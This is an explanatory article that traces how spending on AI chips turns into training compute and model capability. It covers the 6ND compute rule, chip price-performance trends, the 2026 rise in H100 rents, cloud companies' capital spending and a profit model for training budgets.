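# From compute spending and cheaper chips to better AI models: how each link works and where the chain can break

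## The chain and the arithmetic behind it

Many forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence start from spending. If a company spends more on computer chips, and each generation of chips does more computation per dollar, the company can put more computation into training its next model. It can then train a larger model on more text, and such models have so far been better. To put numbers on this, a forecaster has to convert dollars into hours of chip time, chip time into arithmetic operations, operations into a model size and a quantity of text, size and text into a prediction error, and prediction error into what the model can do. The first three conversions are close to simple arithmetic, but the last two rely on patterns that researchers have fitted to earlier models, and those patterns could stop holding.

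### A small training run, from dollars to capability

Forecasters often count in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip made for AI work. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases of AI models and hardware, assumes one rents for $1.90 to $2.20 an hour. At $2 an hour, $167 pays for a run of about 83 hours on a single chip.

The next unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on decimal numbers. An H100 has an advertised peak of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. Real runs fall well short of this because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. The share of the peak that a run achieves is its utilisation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the institute fills in its database, gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large runs. At 40 percent, one H100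 performs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP in 83 hours. This total is the run's training compute, which measures the amount of work done, while FLOP per second measures speed.

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, and its size is the number of parameters it has. Its training text is divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) describes a collection of web pages in which 16.2 billion words became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. The $167 run's 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP is enough to train a model of 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, or one of 2 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens.

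During pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, the model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its error on each token, called the loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If the text runs "the capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5, the loss on that token is 0.69. At a probability of 0.9, it is 0.11. The model's overall loss is the average over a large body of text it has not seen, and lower is better.

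People want a model for what it can do, such as write working code or answer a medical question, rather than for its loss. Researchers measure these abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. The link from loss to benchmark scores is the least reliable in the chain. The chain also omits techniques that developers apply after initial training, such as letting a model compute for longer before it answers. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements come increasingly from these techniques, but that more compute in initial training still helps.

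### Six operations per parameter per token

The claim that 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP will train 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens comes from a short rule:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed. For the small run, 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ gives 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

The 6 comes from counting the arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Most parameters in a language model are weights in large grids of numbers. As a token passes through the model, each weight multiplies one incoming number, and the model adds the product to a running sum. Processing a token therefore takes about 2 operations per parameter. Engineers call this process the forward pass, and it ends with a prediction.

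To learn from the prediction, the training program works backwards from the error and does two calculations for each weight. The first finds how the error would change if that weight changed slightly, which shows which way to adjust it. The second helps pass the error signal back to the previous layer, so that earlier weights can be adjusted too. Each calculation takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, so the backward pass takes about 4 operations per parameter, twice as many as the forward pass, and the two passes together take about 6. For example, a toy layer with three inputs and two outputs has 6 weights, so it needs about 12 operations going forward and 24 going backward, for a total of 36, or 6 per weight.

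Kaplan and colleagues set out this count for the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and stated what it omits. The main omission is attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates each token to the tokens before it. Comparing tokens takes operations that involve no parameters, and their number grows with the length of the text in view. In their formula, the ratio of these extra operations to the 2N forward operations is the length of the text in tokens divided by 12 times the model's width (the count of numbers that represent each token inside the model). One of the models they discuss is 1,600 wide and processes 1,024 tokens at a time, so attention adds about 5 percent. If the same model processed 100,000 tokens at a time, attention would add about five times the 2N operations. The ratio is smaller for wider models, but a forecaster who applies 6ND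 to training on very long documents will undercount the operations.

Mixture-of-experts models need a different correction. Such a model contains many blocks of parameters, called "experts", and uses only a few of them to process each token. The unused parameters add no arithmetic for that token, so Epoch AI counts only the active ones. If a model has 1 trillion parameters and uses 50 billion per token, N in the formula is 50 billion, and using the total would overstate the compute twentyfold. If developers train on the same text several times, each pass counts toward D.

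Studies also differ in what they include in N. A model stores a list of numbers for every entry in its vocabulary, and looking up an entry takes almost no arithmetic. Kaplan and colleagues left these numbers, called embedding parameters, out of N. A well-known 2022 study of the same question, usually called Chinchilla after the model it introduced, included them, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out. The choice hardly changes the parameter count of a big model, but it can change that of a very small one a great deal. A model with two layers and a width of 128, among the smallest that Kaplan and colleagues describe, has about 0.4 million parameters without the embeddings and about 6.8 million with them. Researchers fit scaling laws partly on small models, so the definition can affect the result.

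OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) checked the rule against hardware wherever the data allowed. For AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, counting operations gave 0.0054 petaflop/s-days (one such unit is about 10²⁰ operations). An estimate based on two graphics chips running for five to six days, at an assumed utilisation of 33 percent, gave 0.0058. The two methods do not always agree so closely, and OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three. Errors can be much larger for recent models because developers have stopped publishing the details. Epoch AI gives its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 its lowest confidence grade, which allows for an error of a factor of 31 in either direction.

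### Moore's law and the break from it

Moore's law is the observation that the computing power of a microchip doubles about every two years. For most of the history of computing, a forecaster could rely on that trend alone. An addendum to OpenAI's analysis *AI and Compute* found that the compute used by notable AI systems grew at roughly that pace from 1959 until 2012. Growth then accelerated, and between AlexNet in 2012 and the game-playing program AlphaGo Zero in 2017, the compute used in the largest training runs increased more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. Doubling every two years would have produced a sevenfold increase. A later analysis from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also titled *AI and Compute*, links the faster growth to AlexNet's success, which drew researchers to deep learning and its heavy demand for computation.

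OpenAI gave some credit to specialised hardware, but attributed most of the growth in compute to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and to their employers being willing to pay. Within two months, according to the 2019 forum post *On AI and Compute*, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that budgets would eventually stop the trend, because the compute a dollar could buy was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly than the compute in the largest projects. The same post describes a more awkward objection from the researcher Ben Garfinkel. If AI's recent advances had required 300,000 times more compute, then perhaps compute produces less progress than people had supposed.

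Answering Garfinkel requires a measure of how much compute improves models, and in 2018 there was little beyond a general impression that more compute helped. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues provided a measure by training models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found that loss fell along smooth curves as parameters, data and compute grew. Doubling the parameters, with enough data to match, cut the loss by about 5 percent. The formulas fitted to these curves are called scaling laws, and they connected the two halves of the chain by letting a forecaster predict loss from a budget. How much a 5 percent cut in loss matters is a separate question, and on that question Garfinkel's worry still has some force.

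### How much is spending and how much is cheaper chips

Training compute equals the dollars spent on a run multiplied by the compute that each dollar buys. When two quantities multiply, so do their growth rates, which makes the growth of compute easy to split. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, has the figures. Training costs are rising 3.5 times a year. The performance of AI chips per dollar, or price-performance, is rising 1.49 times a year. Then

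3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2

and the dashboard's separate measurement of training compute, for the leading language models since 2020, is growth of 5 times a year.

Spending accounts for about 76 percent of the growth in compute and price-performance for 24 percent, measured on a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors become added ones. At current growth rates, budgets would grow 150-fold over four years, while a dollar would buy about five times as much computing. If budgets froze, compute would double every 1.7 years, roughly the old pace of Moore's law, instead of every 5.2 months. A forecast that compute will keep growing fivefold a year is therefore mostly a forecast about corporate budgets.

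The match between 5.2 and 5 is less impressive than it looks, partly because the three rates do not cover the same years. Compute growth runs from 2020, the cost figure on the dashboard has no dates, and Epoch AI fitted the price-performance trend to the twelve quarters from early 2023 to the end of 2025. Within those twelve quarters, price-performance barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The intervals are also wide. The 90 percent interval for price-performance growth is 36 to 66 percent a year, and Epoch AI's interval for compute growth is 4 to 6 times, so many pairs of cost and price-performance figures would give a result within the compute range.

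Using a different cost trend gives a result outside that range. Epoch AI finds that spending on large training runs has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year, based on data that begin in 2016. Multiplying that by 1.49 gives compute growth of 3.6 times a year, which is well below 5 and also below the 4.2 times a year that Epoch AI measures for compute since 2018.

The two factors also do not quite match in what they measure. The price-performance figure uses the purchase price of chips and their peak speed, but chips make up only about half the cost of a training run, and utilisation may be rising. The figure also excludes the speed a chip gains from using shorter numbers, whereas Epoch AI's compute estimates count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. A developer who switches to 8-bit training therefore gets more FLOP per dollar, but the 1.49 does not include this gain.

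Spending still accounts for the larger share of the growth, at 69 percent even with the 2.4 figure. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, which goes back to 2010 and covers a much wider set of models, also attributes most of the growth to increased spending. A physical breakdown supports this too. Epoch AI estimates that since 2018 the number of chips in a leading training run has grown by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of the run by 1.53, and the speed of each chip by 1.41. More chips and longer runs cost more money, and so does some of the extra speed. After inflation, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what its P100 did in 2016, though it delivers about 200 times the performance.

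### A run costing 1 billion dollars

The example for the rest of the chain is a final training run, the one that produces the released model, with a budget of 1 billion dollars. The budget covers chip time at rental prices, but not salaries or earlier experiments.

At $2 an hour, $1 billion buys 500 million H100-hours, equivalent to running 100,000 chips for about seven months. Each chip has a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so at 30 to 50 percent utilisation the total is between 5 × 10²⁶ and 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

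The nearest real case is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and which Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that it cost $490 million and used 246 million H100-hours. At that rate, a billion-dollar run would reach about 10²⁷ FLOP, a little above the range just calculated, because the Grok 4 estimates imply a high utilisation of about 56 percent. The run may have been unusually efficient or used a shorter number format for part of the work. It is just as likely that one of the estimates is off, since they rest largely on public statements from xAI that Epoch AI calls vague.

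At the cautious end of the range, the budget is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Under the 6ND rule, that is enough to train a model with about 2 trillion parameters on 41 trillion tokens, or some 29 trillion words at the ratio that Kaplan and colleagues found. The same compute could instead train a model with 1 trillion parameters on 82 trillion tokens.

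## Working out how much computing a dollar buys

A developer can turn a training budget into an amount of computing with one formula:

FLOP = (dollars ÷ rent per chip-hour) × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation

Dividing the budget by the hourly rent per chip gives the number of chip-hours, and multiplying by 3,600 converts these to chip-seconds. A company that owns its chips uses its own hourly cost per chip instead.

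The uncertainty is all in the inputs, which forecasters often project from a general sense that chips keep getting cheaper. That idea covers four different quantities. Transistor density is the number of switches a manufacturer fits on a given area of silicon. Peak speed is the number of operations per second a chip can perform when all its arithmetic units are busy. Purchase price-performance is peak speed divided by the price of the chip. Rent is the hourly price of using the chip, which is what a developer without its own data centre pays. These quantities do not always change together. For example, a manufacturer can pack transistors more tightly without making each one cheaper, and a cloud company can raise the rent on a three-year-old chip whose speed has not changed.

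### Transistor density and its limits

Gordon Moore's 1965 observation was about the number of transistors on a chip at the lowest price per transistor. Constantin points out in the 2023 essay *The Transistor Cliff* that only half of this still holds. Density has kept growing, but the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011, with the 28-nanometre manufacturing generation. By the 3-nanometre generation, it had risen back to its level from around 2005.

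Even so, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 gives about 37 times as much computing per dollar as the P100 did in 2016. If transistors did not get cheaper, most of that gain probably came from chip design, especially circuits that do only the matrix multiplications neural networks need. Constantin gives the example of Google's third-generation TPU, a chip made only for machine learning, which had two to four times the peak speed of Nvidia's V100 even though its transistors came from an older, coarser manufacturing process.

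Constantin expects transistors to stop shrinking around 2030, for two physical reasons. First, as a transistor gets smaller, the energy needed to switch it falls towards the energy of random heat, and if it fell that far, the transistor would start to switch by itself. The shortest workable gate (the part that turns the current on and off) is 4 to 5 nanometres long, according to a 2015 estimate. Second, manufacturers print circuits with ultraviolet light, which cannot resolve details much smaller than half its wavelength. Paolo Gargini, who chairs the industry's planning roadmap, predicted that this technique would reach its limit around 2029.

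There are ways around both. Manufacturers can stack transistors in layers, which Constantin thinks could raise density at least tenfold by 2030, though heat is harder to remove from a stack. More specialised chips might be up to ten times faster. Switches that use light, or other replacements for the transistor, might bring a further gain of anywhere from fivefold to a thousandfold, or might never reach production. Most of this can be left out of a forecast for the next two or three years, but it matters for a forecast to 2035. Ten more years at the recent growth rate of 49 percent would mean a further 54-fold gain in price-performance, and much of that would have to come after transistors had stopped shrinking.

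### What chip buyers got for their money

The 49 percent comes from an Epoch AI study of 24 chips made by or for Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter from early 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI added up the peak speed of all the chips sold and divided it by the total buyers paid for them, in 2025 dollars. This weights each chip by the money spent on it. In the last quarter of 2025, buyers spent about $60 billion. About $32 billion went on the GB300, which gave 2.33 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price, and $15.5 billion went on the slightly older GB200, which gave 1.76 times as much. The average across all chips sold that quarter was about 2.3 times the H100's figure, up from about 0.9 times at the start of 2023.

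This kind of average hardly moves while customers keep buying the same product. In the second quarter of 2024, about 70 percent of spending still went on the H100 and the closely related H200, and Epoch AI puts the H100's price at $30,000 in 2023 and $28,000 in 2024. Price-performance was then growing by only 6 percent a year. The jump came as the Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300, rose from 20 percent of spending at the end of 2024 to 79 percent a year later.

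The 49 percent trend is fitted across a flat period and a steep one, so it is a poor guide to any single year. Epoch AI's interval of 36 to 66 percent covers the uncertainty in the trend but not the swings around it, which were larger. Someone forecasting 2027 would do better to estimate when the next generation of chips will make up most purchases.

The study also measures price differently for different sellers. Google and Amazon design their own chips, so Epoch AI used what they pay their manufacturing partners. For Nvidia it used the price customers pay, which includes a large profit margin. That is one reason Google's TPU v6e scores 5.88 and Nvidia's GB300 only 2.33. An outside customer would not get the TPU at that price. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American limits on exports to China, is at the low end with a score of 0.32, yet buyers still spent $4.4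 billion on it in the first quarter of 2025.

Earlier estimates of the same trend were lower, at 30 to 37 percent a year. Such estimates usually plot each chip once, at its release date and launch price, regardless of how many units it sold. This probably explains most of the gap, since Epoch AI's own figures give a similar growth rate when each chip is counted once. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, scores 0.63, and the GB300, which reached buyers five years later, scores 2.30. That is growth of 30 percent a year, or about 34 percent after correcting the A100's price for inflation between 2020 and 2023. Starting from the P100 in 2016 instead gives 49 percent, because Nvidia introduced its dedicated multiplication circuits between the P100 and the A100. The higher figure is therefore weak evidence that progress has sped up. For a forecast of several years, anything from 30 to 50 percent is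 defensible.

### Shorter numbers

Chips can store a number in 16, 8 or 4 bits. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can process more of them per second. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI excluded this gain from the 49 percent figure by multiplying each chip's speed by the length of the numbers in bits. Since 989 × 16 and 1,978 × 8 are equal, the H100 gets the same score in either format.

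If every developer had moved from 16-bit to 8-bit training between early 2023 and the end of 2025, operations per dollar would have grown by about 90 percent a year. The correction for number length is exact only if a chip's speed doubles whenever the length halves. A chip that runs 4-bit arithmetic at more than four times its 16-bit speed still scores higher after the correction, though a developer who trains in 16 bits doesn't benefit from the extra speed.

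The gain from using fewer bits per number is limited. Going from 16 bits to 8 doubles the number of operations, and going to 4 doubles it again, but after that there are few bits left to cut. A forecaster who includes this gain should add it as one or two separate steps, not as part of the annual growth rate.

### Rents went up in 2026

Until late 2025, most people in the industry expected H100 rents to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived. One-year H100 contracts had already fallen from $2.70–$3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023 to $1.45–$1.95 in October 2025, according to *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, a page of price data from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis.

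The typical price of a one-year contract then rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). This 38 percent increase meant that each dollar rented 28 percent less time on the same chip. It also returned the rent to its level in the spring of 2024.

SemiAnalysis attributes the rise partly to demand. AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, use far more computing than a chatbot answering one question, and image and video generation were also growing quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in about three months. The other cause was the price of memory chips. In early 2026, contract prices for two common types were heading for four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than the increase in their parts costs, and some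 cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new data centres, which left fewer chips to rent.

SemiAnalysis helps AI companies find chips to rent and sells data on the market, so it has some incentive to report dramatic changes. But its index draws on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers, which it checks against actual transactions, and it covers contracts, which account for most of the business. Its broader composite index, which also includes posted prices and gives large cloud companies extra weight, did not show the change. That index was $2.84 in October 2025 and $2.80 in March 2026. Companies that rent out chips on demand rarely change their posted prices. When demand rises, they sell out instead, as they had with H100s by February 2026, so a forecaster who relied on posted prices would have missed the shortage.

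Rents were higher still by the autumn. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October, according to an index of deals at specialist AI cloud companies, while the median advertised price was $3.53. On 28 November the H100 rented for $2.95, up 2.1 percent in a week, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The two articles may rely on different indexes, so the actual increase between those dates could be smaller than it looks. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, also found that chip rents had risen over the year, while the prices AI companies charge their customers had fallen.

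Going into December, the market for newer chips showed signs of weakening. The rent for Nvidia's B300 fell 5.7 percent in the last week of November, to $10.85 an hour, though the B200 rose to $9.52. Parekh (2026), in the 30 November newsletter post *AI*, reports that SpaceX had cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11 and that Anthropic was handing chips back. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus, and in its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers say start-ups are quietly looking for someone to take over their capacity. None of this had yet lowered the H100's rent. If the surplus lasts, that rent will probably fall too, since a customer who can get a Blackwell chip cheaply has less reason to pay $2.95 an hour for an H100.

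### Why peak speed is a poor guide to useful work

The November rents were not proportional to the chips' peak speeds. An H200 cost $6.88 an hour, more than twice as much as an H100, though the two have the same peak speed. The H200 does have more and faster memory. A B200 cost 3.2 times as much as an H100 for about 2.3 times the peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Some of this may be noise, since the H200's rent jumped 14.7 percent that week, but customers also have good reason to pay for more than peak speed.

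A chip can only do arithmetic on numbers that have reached it. The H100's memory delivers about 3.35 trillion bytes per second, while its arithmetic units can perform 989 trillion operations per second, so the chip has to do about 300 operations with every byte it fetches or it will sit idle part of the time. A 16-bit parameter takes up 2 bytes, and processing one token takes 2 operations per parameter, or one operation per byte. If the chip fetched all the parameters to process a single token, it would run at about 0.3 percent of its peak. Processing 300 tokens together avoids this, because the chip uses each parameter 300 times before fetching the next. Training processes many thousands of tokens at once, so it can keep the chip fairly busy. This is harder in inference, the running of a finished model, because a model writes its answer one token at a time, so the operator has to combine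 many users' requests.

Networking takes up a further share of the chips' time. In a large run, thousands of chips each hold part of the model or part of the data, and they must exchange results before any of them can continue. Constantin notes that utilisation falls as the number of chips grows, because more of the time goes on sending data. She puts utilisation during training at 30 to 75 percent at best, with about 60 percent the highest anyone had observed on Nvidia's A100. She also writes that memory access took up 40 percent of training time even for the most efficient models.

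Software can recover some of the loss. FlashAttention, a way of computing attention with fewer memory reads and writes, tripled the training speed of GPT-2, although Constantin thinks the gain for most models would be smaller. Utilisation therefore depends partly on engineering effort, so two companies with identical chips can get quite different amounts of training from them.

Constantin also shows how badly a forecast can go wrong by treating one bottleneck as fixed. Over 20 years, peak speeds had risen 90,000-fold, but the bandwidth of ordinary memory had risen only 30-fold. She calculated that if memory set the limit, training compute could grow no more than threefold by 2030. Training compute passed that limit within about two years. The outside estimates she quotes for GPT-4, of 400 billion to 1 trillion parameters and 8 trillion tokens, imply 2 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP under the 6ND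 rule. Epoch AI puts Grok 4, from July 2025, at 5 × 10²⁶, or 10 to 26 times as much. Her bandwidth trend was for ordinary memory, but AI chips use a much faster stacked kind (about 40 times as expensive per gigabyte, by her figures). Each chip also has its own memory, so adding chips to a cluster increases its total bandwidth. She presented the threefold limit as one scenario among several, and expected better memory or software to loosen it.

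Peak speed can also understate progress. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity, measured by peak 8-bit speed, had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of peak speed was therefore doing about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Measuring this requires tests that resemble the real workload. SemiAnalysis runs one such benchmark on more than 1,000 chips. Its older tests gave a model a fixed 8,000 tokens to read and 1,000 to write, and it has since added recorded traffic from coding agents.

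That 1.8 measures a gain in running models, where memory and the links between chips matter most, so a forecaster should not multiply a training budget by it. SemiAnalysis makes the same distinction in its report on the shortage, saying that the largest mixture-of-experts models run best on racks of 72 linked GB300s but that an H100 can still be the best value for training. The gain in running models would also explain why renters pay so much extra for a B200. Some of the gain also applies to training that uses reinforcement learning, because the model has to write many answers before the good ones can be rewarded.

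### The billion-dollar run at different rents

The first estimate for the billion-dollar run assumed a rent of $2 an hour per H100, which now looks too low. At $2.50, $1 billion buys 400 million H100-hours, or 1.44 × 10¹² seconds of chip time. Running at their peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the chips would perform 1.42 × 10²⁷ FLOP in that time. At 35 percent utilisation, they would perform about 5 × 10²⁶. The table repeats the calculation for the two contract prices and the late-November rent, with results in units of 10²⁶ FLOP.

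| Rent per H100-hour | H100-hours (millions) | At 30% utilisation | At 35% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.70 (one-year contract, October 2025) | 588 | 6.3 | 7.3 | 10.5 |
| $2.35 (one-year contract, March 2026) | 426 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 7.6 |
| $2.50 (working assumption) | 400 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| $2.95 (index, late November 2026) | 339 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 6.0 |

At 35 percent utilisation, the rise in contract prices over five months reduced the run's compute by 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If purchase price-performance grew at 49 percent a year, it would take about ten months to make up that loss. Utilisation matters about as much as rent. A developer who pays $2.95 and reaches 50 percent utilisation gets more training done per dollar than one who pays $2.35 and reaches 35 percent.

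For a company that owns its chips, an H100 bought for $26,000 and used around the clock for four years costs $0.74 an hour. Since chips are about half the cost of a run, the full cost is roughly $1.50 an hour, and at that rate $1 billion buys about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An owner who bought before memory prices jumped paid nothing extra in 2026, but gave up the higher rent it could have charged for the chips.

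The largest AI developers are somewhere between owners and ordinary renters. SemiAnalysis reports that they mostly sign contracts of four or five years, often for 24,000 or more GB300s. The hourly price they pay in 2026 depends largely on the year they signed.

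## Projecting spending and the chips and power it can obtain

A billion-dollar training run is no longer a big purchase for the largest AI developers. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the three months to September 2026, so $1 billion would cover about nine days of its spending. A forecast for 2027 or 2028 depends on how fast these budgets can keep growing, and on whether chip factories, power stations and builders can keep up.

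### What companies have spent so far

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, and its spending has since grown about fourfold a year. OpenAI's has grown about threefold a year. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

Both companies rent most of their chips, so other companies own most of the hardware and buildings. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also finds that these five companies' capital spending, which pays for long-lived assets such as chips and buildings, has grown about 70 percent a year since early 2023. Recent growth has been faster. *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, a chart by the American fund manager Vanguard, puts the large cloud companies' spending at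 $241 billion in 2024, $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026.

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, leaves out Oracle and counts more than $210 billion in spending by the other four companies in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 percent from a year earlier. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in all of 2026 and more in 2027, when Fitzgerald thinks the total will probably reach $1 trillion.

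Forecasts of this spending have been accurate one quarter ahead. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Epoch AI projected $155.1 billion for the first quarter in February 2026, and the companies spent $156.1 billion. Full-year forecasts have been much too low. The Next Web (2026) reports that Wall Street's average forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. That is a reason to doubt the analysts in Vanguard's chart, who expect about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and roughly the same every year until 2030. If they are right, the computing capacity added each year will grow only as fast as chips improve, or about 1.5 times a year at the recent price-performance trend.

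The simplest way to project the cost of the largest training run is to extend the past trend from the largest known cost, $490 million for Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch AI has published estimates of 3.5 and 2.4 times a year for the growth in cost. At the faster rate, the largest run passes $1 billion in early 2026 and reaches about $3 billion at the end of 2026, $10 billion at the end of 2027 and $36 billion at the end of 2028. At the slower rate, it reaches about $10 billion at the end of 2028.

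### How revenue pays for the next round

So far the chain has run one way, from money to models. But better models also bring in revenue, which pays for more compute, which trains better models. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, estimate that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. (The two companies count differently. When a customer buys through a cloud platform, Anthropic books the full price and OpenAI only its own cut.)

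Companies differ in whether their revenue covers their compute spending. Anthropic's annualised revenue reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July, enough to cover a compute bill that was running at about $40 billion a year by the third quarter. OpenAI's revenue was a little over $40 billion a year, less than the $50 billion it has committed to compute. Investors have to supply the difference, and do so because they expect much higher revenue later. The podcaster Dwarkesh repeats an industry joke that companies sell access to models to persuade investors to pay for training bigger ones.

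Because of this feedback, a forecaster can't treat spending growth as independent of how good the models are. A disappointing model would lower revenue and expectations, which would shrink the budget for the next model. The reverse happened in late 2025, when coding agents became good enough for many companies to pay for, and Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in one quarter.

You and Bye consider two readings of that jump. It may be a single growth spurt like the one after ChatGPT's launch, when OpenAI's revenue rose more than tenfold in a year and growth then slowed to a tripling. Or each new level of ability may open a new market, so fast growth could continue for longer. There is some evidence that growth slowed within 2026, as combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again, but You and Bye warn that the dates and amounts are too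 rough to take literally. They add that revenue would keep rising for a while even if models stopped improving, because more people would take up the existing ones, so a quarter of strong revenue growth is weak evidence that the latest training run paid for itself.

If AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would reach the size of today's world economy in about six years. Before then, either the growth will slow or AI will have changed the economy a great deal.

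### How much growth would be profitable

A company can raise money for a larger training run and still lose by it. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, work out how fast a training budget could grow at a company that wanted the largest possible profit. Their imaginary company has no competitors and gets its training data free. It chooses the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the number of tokens T that it sells to customers. Its profit is

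T × (ω × f(q) − δ × T) − (6ND + 2NT) ÷ E

The first part is revenue, the number of tokens sold times the price per token. The price rises with the model's quality q and falls as the company sells more tokens. The constants ω and δ describe the customers. The second part is cost. Training takes 6ND operations, answering customers takes 2N operations per token, and E is the number of operations a dollar buys. Quality depends on whichever of N and D limits the model, so the company does best by increasing both together.

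The result depends mostly on f, the function that converts quality into the price customers will pay. Hao and Merrill assume that each customer buys only when the model passes their own quality threshold, and the parameter γ describes how those thresholds are spread. At γ = −1, the price rises in proportion to quality. At γ = 0, it rises with the logarithm of quality, so each doubling of quality adds the same amount to the price. They take γ = 0 as a reasonable default but are very unsure of it.

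They then put in Epoch AI's estimates from May 2026, which had operations per dollar growing 1.37 times a year and training methods becoming 3 times as efficient. The most that a profit-seeking company's training budget could grow is then 4.1 times a year at γ = 0 and 7.6 times at γ = −1. If chips stopped improving, the limits would be 3 and 4.7. (The formula for γ = −1, with the inputs they give, actually comes to 8.6 and 4.8, but this doesn't affect the argument.)

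Hao and Merrill compare these limits with the fivefold yearly growth in training compute and conclude that, at γ = 0, companies are expanding faster than is profitable. But the limits are on growth in spending, not compute. When a dollar buys 1.37 times as many operations each year, fivefold growth in compute requires only about 3.6 times as much spending (5 ÷ 1.37), which is below the limit of 4.1. The theory rules out the current pace only if chips stop improving, because fivefold growth in compute would then require fivefold growth in spending, which is above the limit in both cases.

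However, the limits are only upper bounds, which Hao and Merrill think they could tighten. At γ = 0 the bound is very loose. If the cost of answering customers is small, setting the derivative of profit to zero gives a best training budget proportional to ln q. When quality rises by the same percentage every year, this budget therefore grows by a fixed amount every year, and a budget that grows by a steady percentage eventually exceeds it. At γ = −1, the same calculation allows the budget to grow about 5.5 times a year, well above 3.6.

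Revenue growth gives some evidence about which case better describes how customers value quality. In the model, revenue at γ = 0 grows with the square of ln q, so it cannot keep multiplying severalfold every year. At γ = −1, revenue multiplies by about 5.5 each year. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 4.7-fold in 2025, which is much closer to the γ = −1 case. But the model holds the pool of customers fixed, while some of the real growth came from people trying AI for the first time.

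Competition could change the answer too, since a company that fears losing customers to a rival may spend more than a monopolist would. A shortage of text could also change it, because with a fixed amount of data, better chips lower the most profitable training budget by letting the company train the same model for less. Hao and Merrill also leave out the possibility that better models speed up the research behind chips and training methods, which would raise the limits.

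### Borrowing and the autumn fall in AI shares

The large cloud companies paid for most of their early AI spending out of the cash their businesses produced. That cash has grown about 23 percent a year, while capital spending has grown 70 percent, and in a June 2026 analysis Epoch AI projected that capital spending would catch up around the third quarter. It nearly did. Fitzgerald reports that in that quarter Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more cash than they took in. Over the previous twelve months, the four companies in Fitzgerald's count still had $62 billion left after capital spending, down 70 percent from a year earlier. To keep increasing their spending at this rate, they will have to borrow, sell shares or run down their savings.

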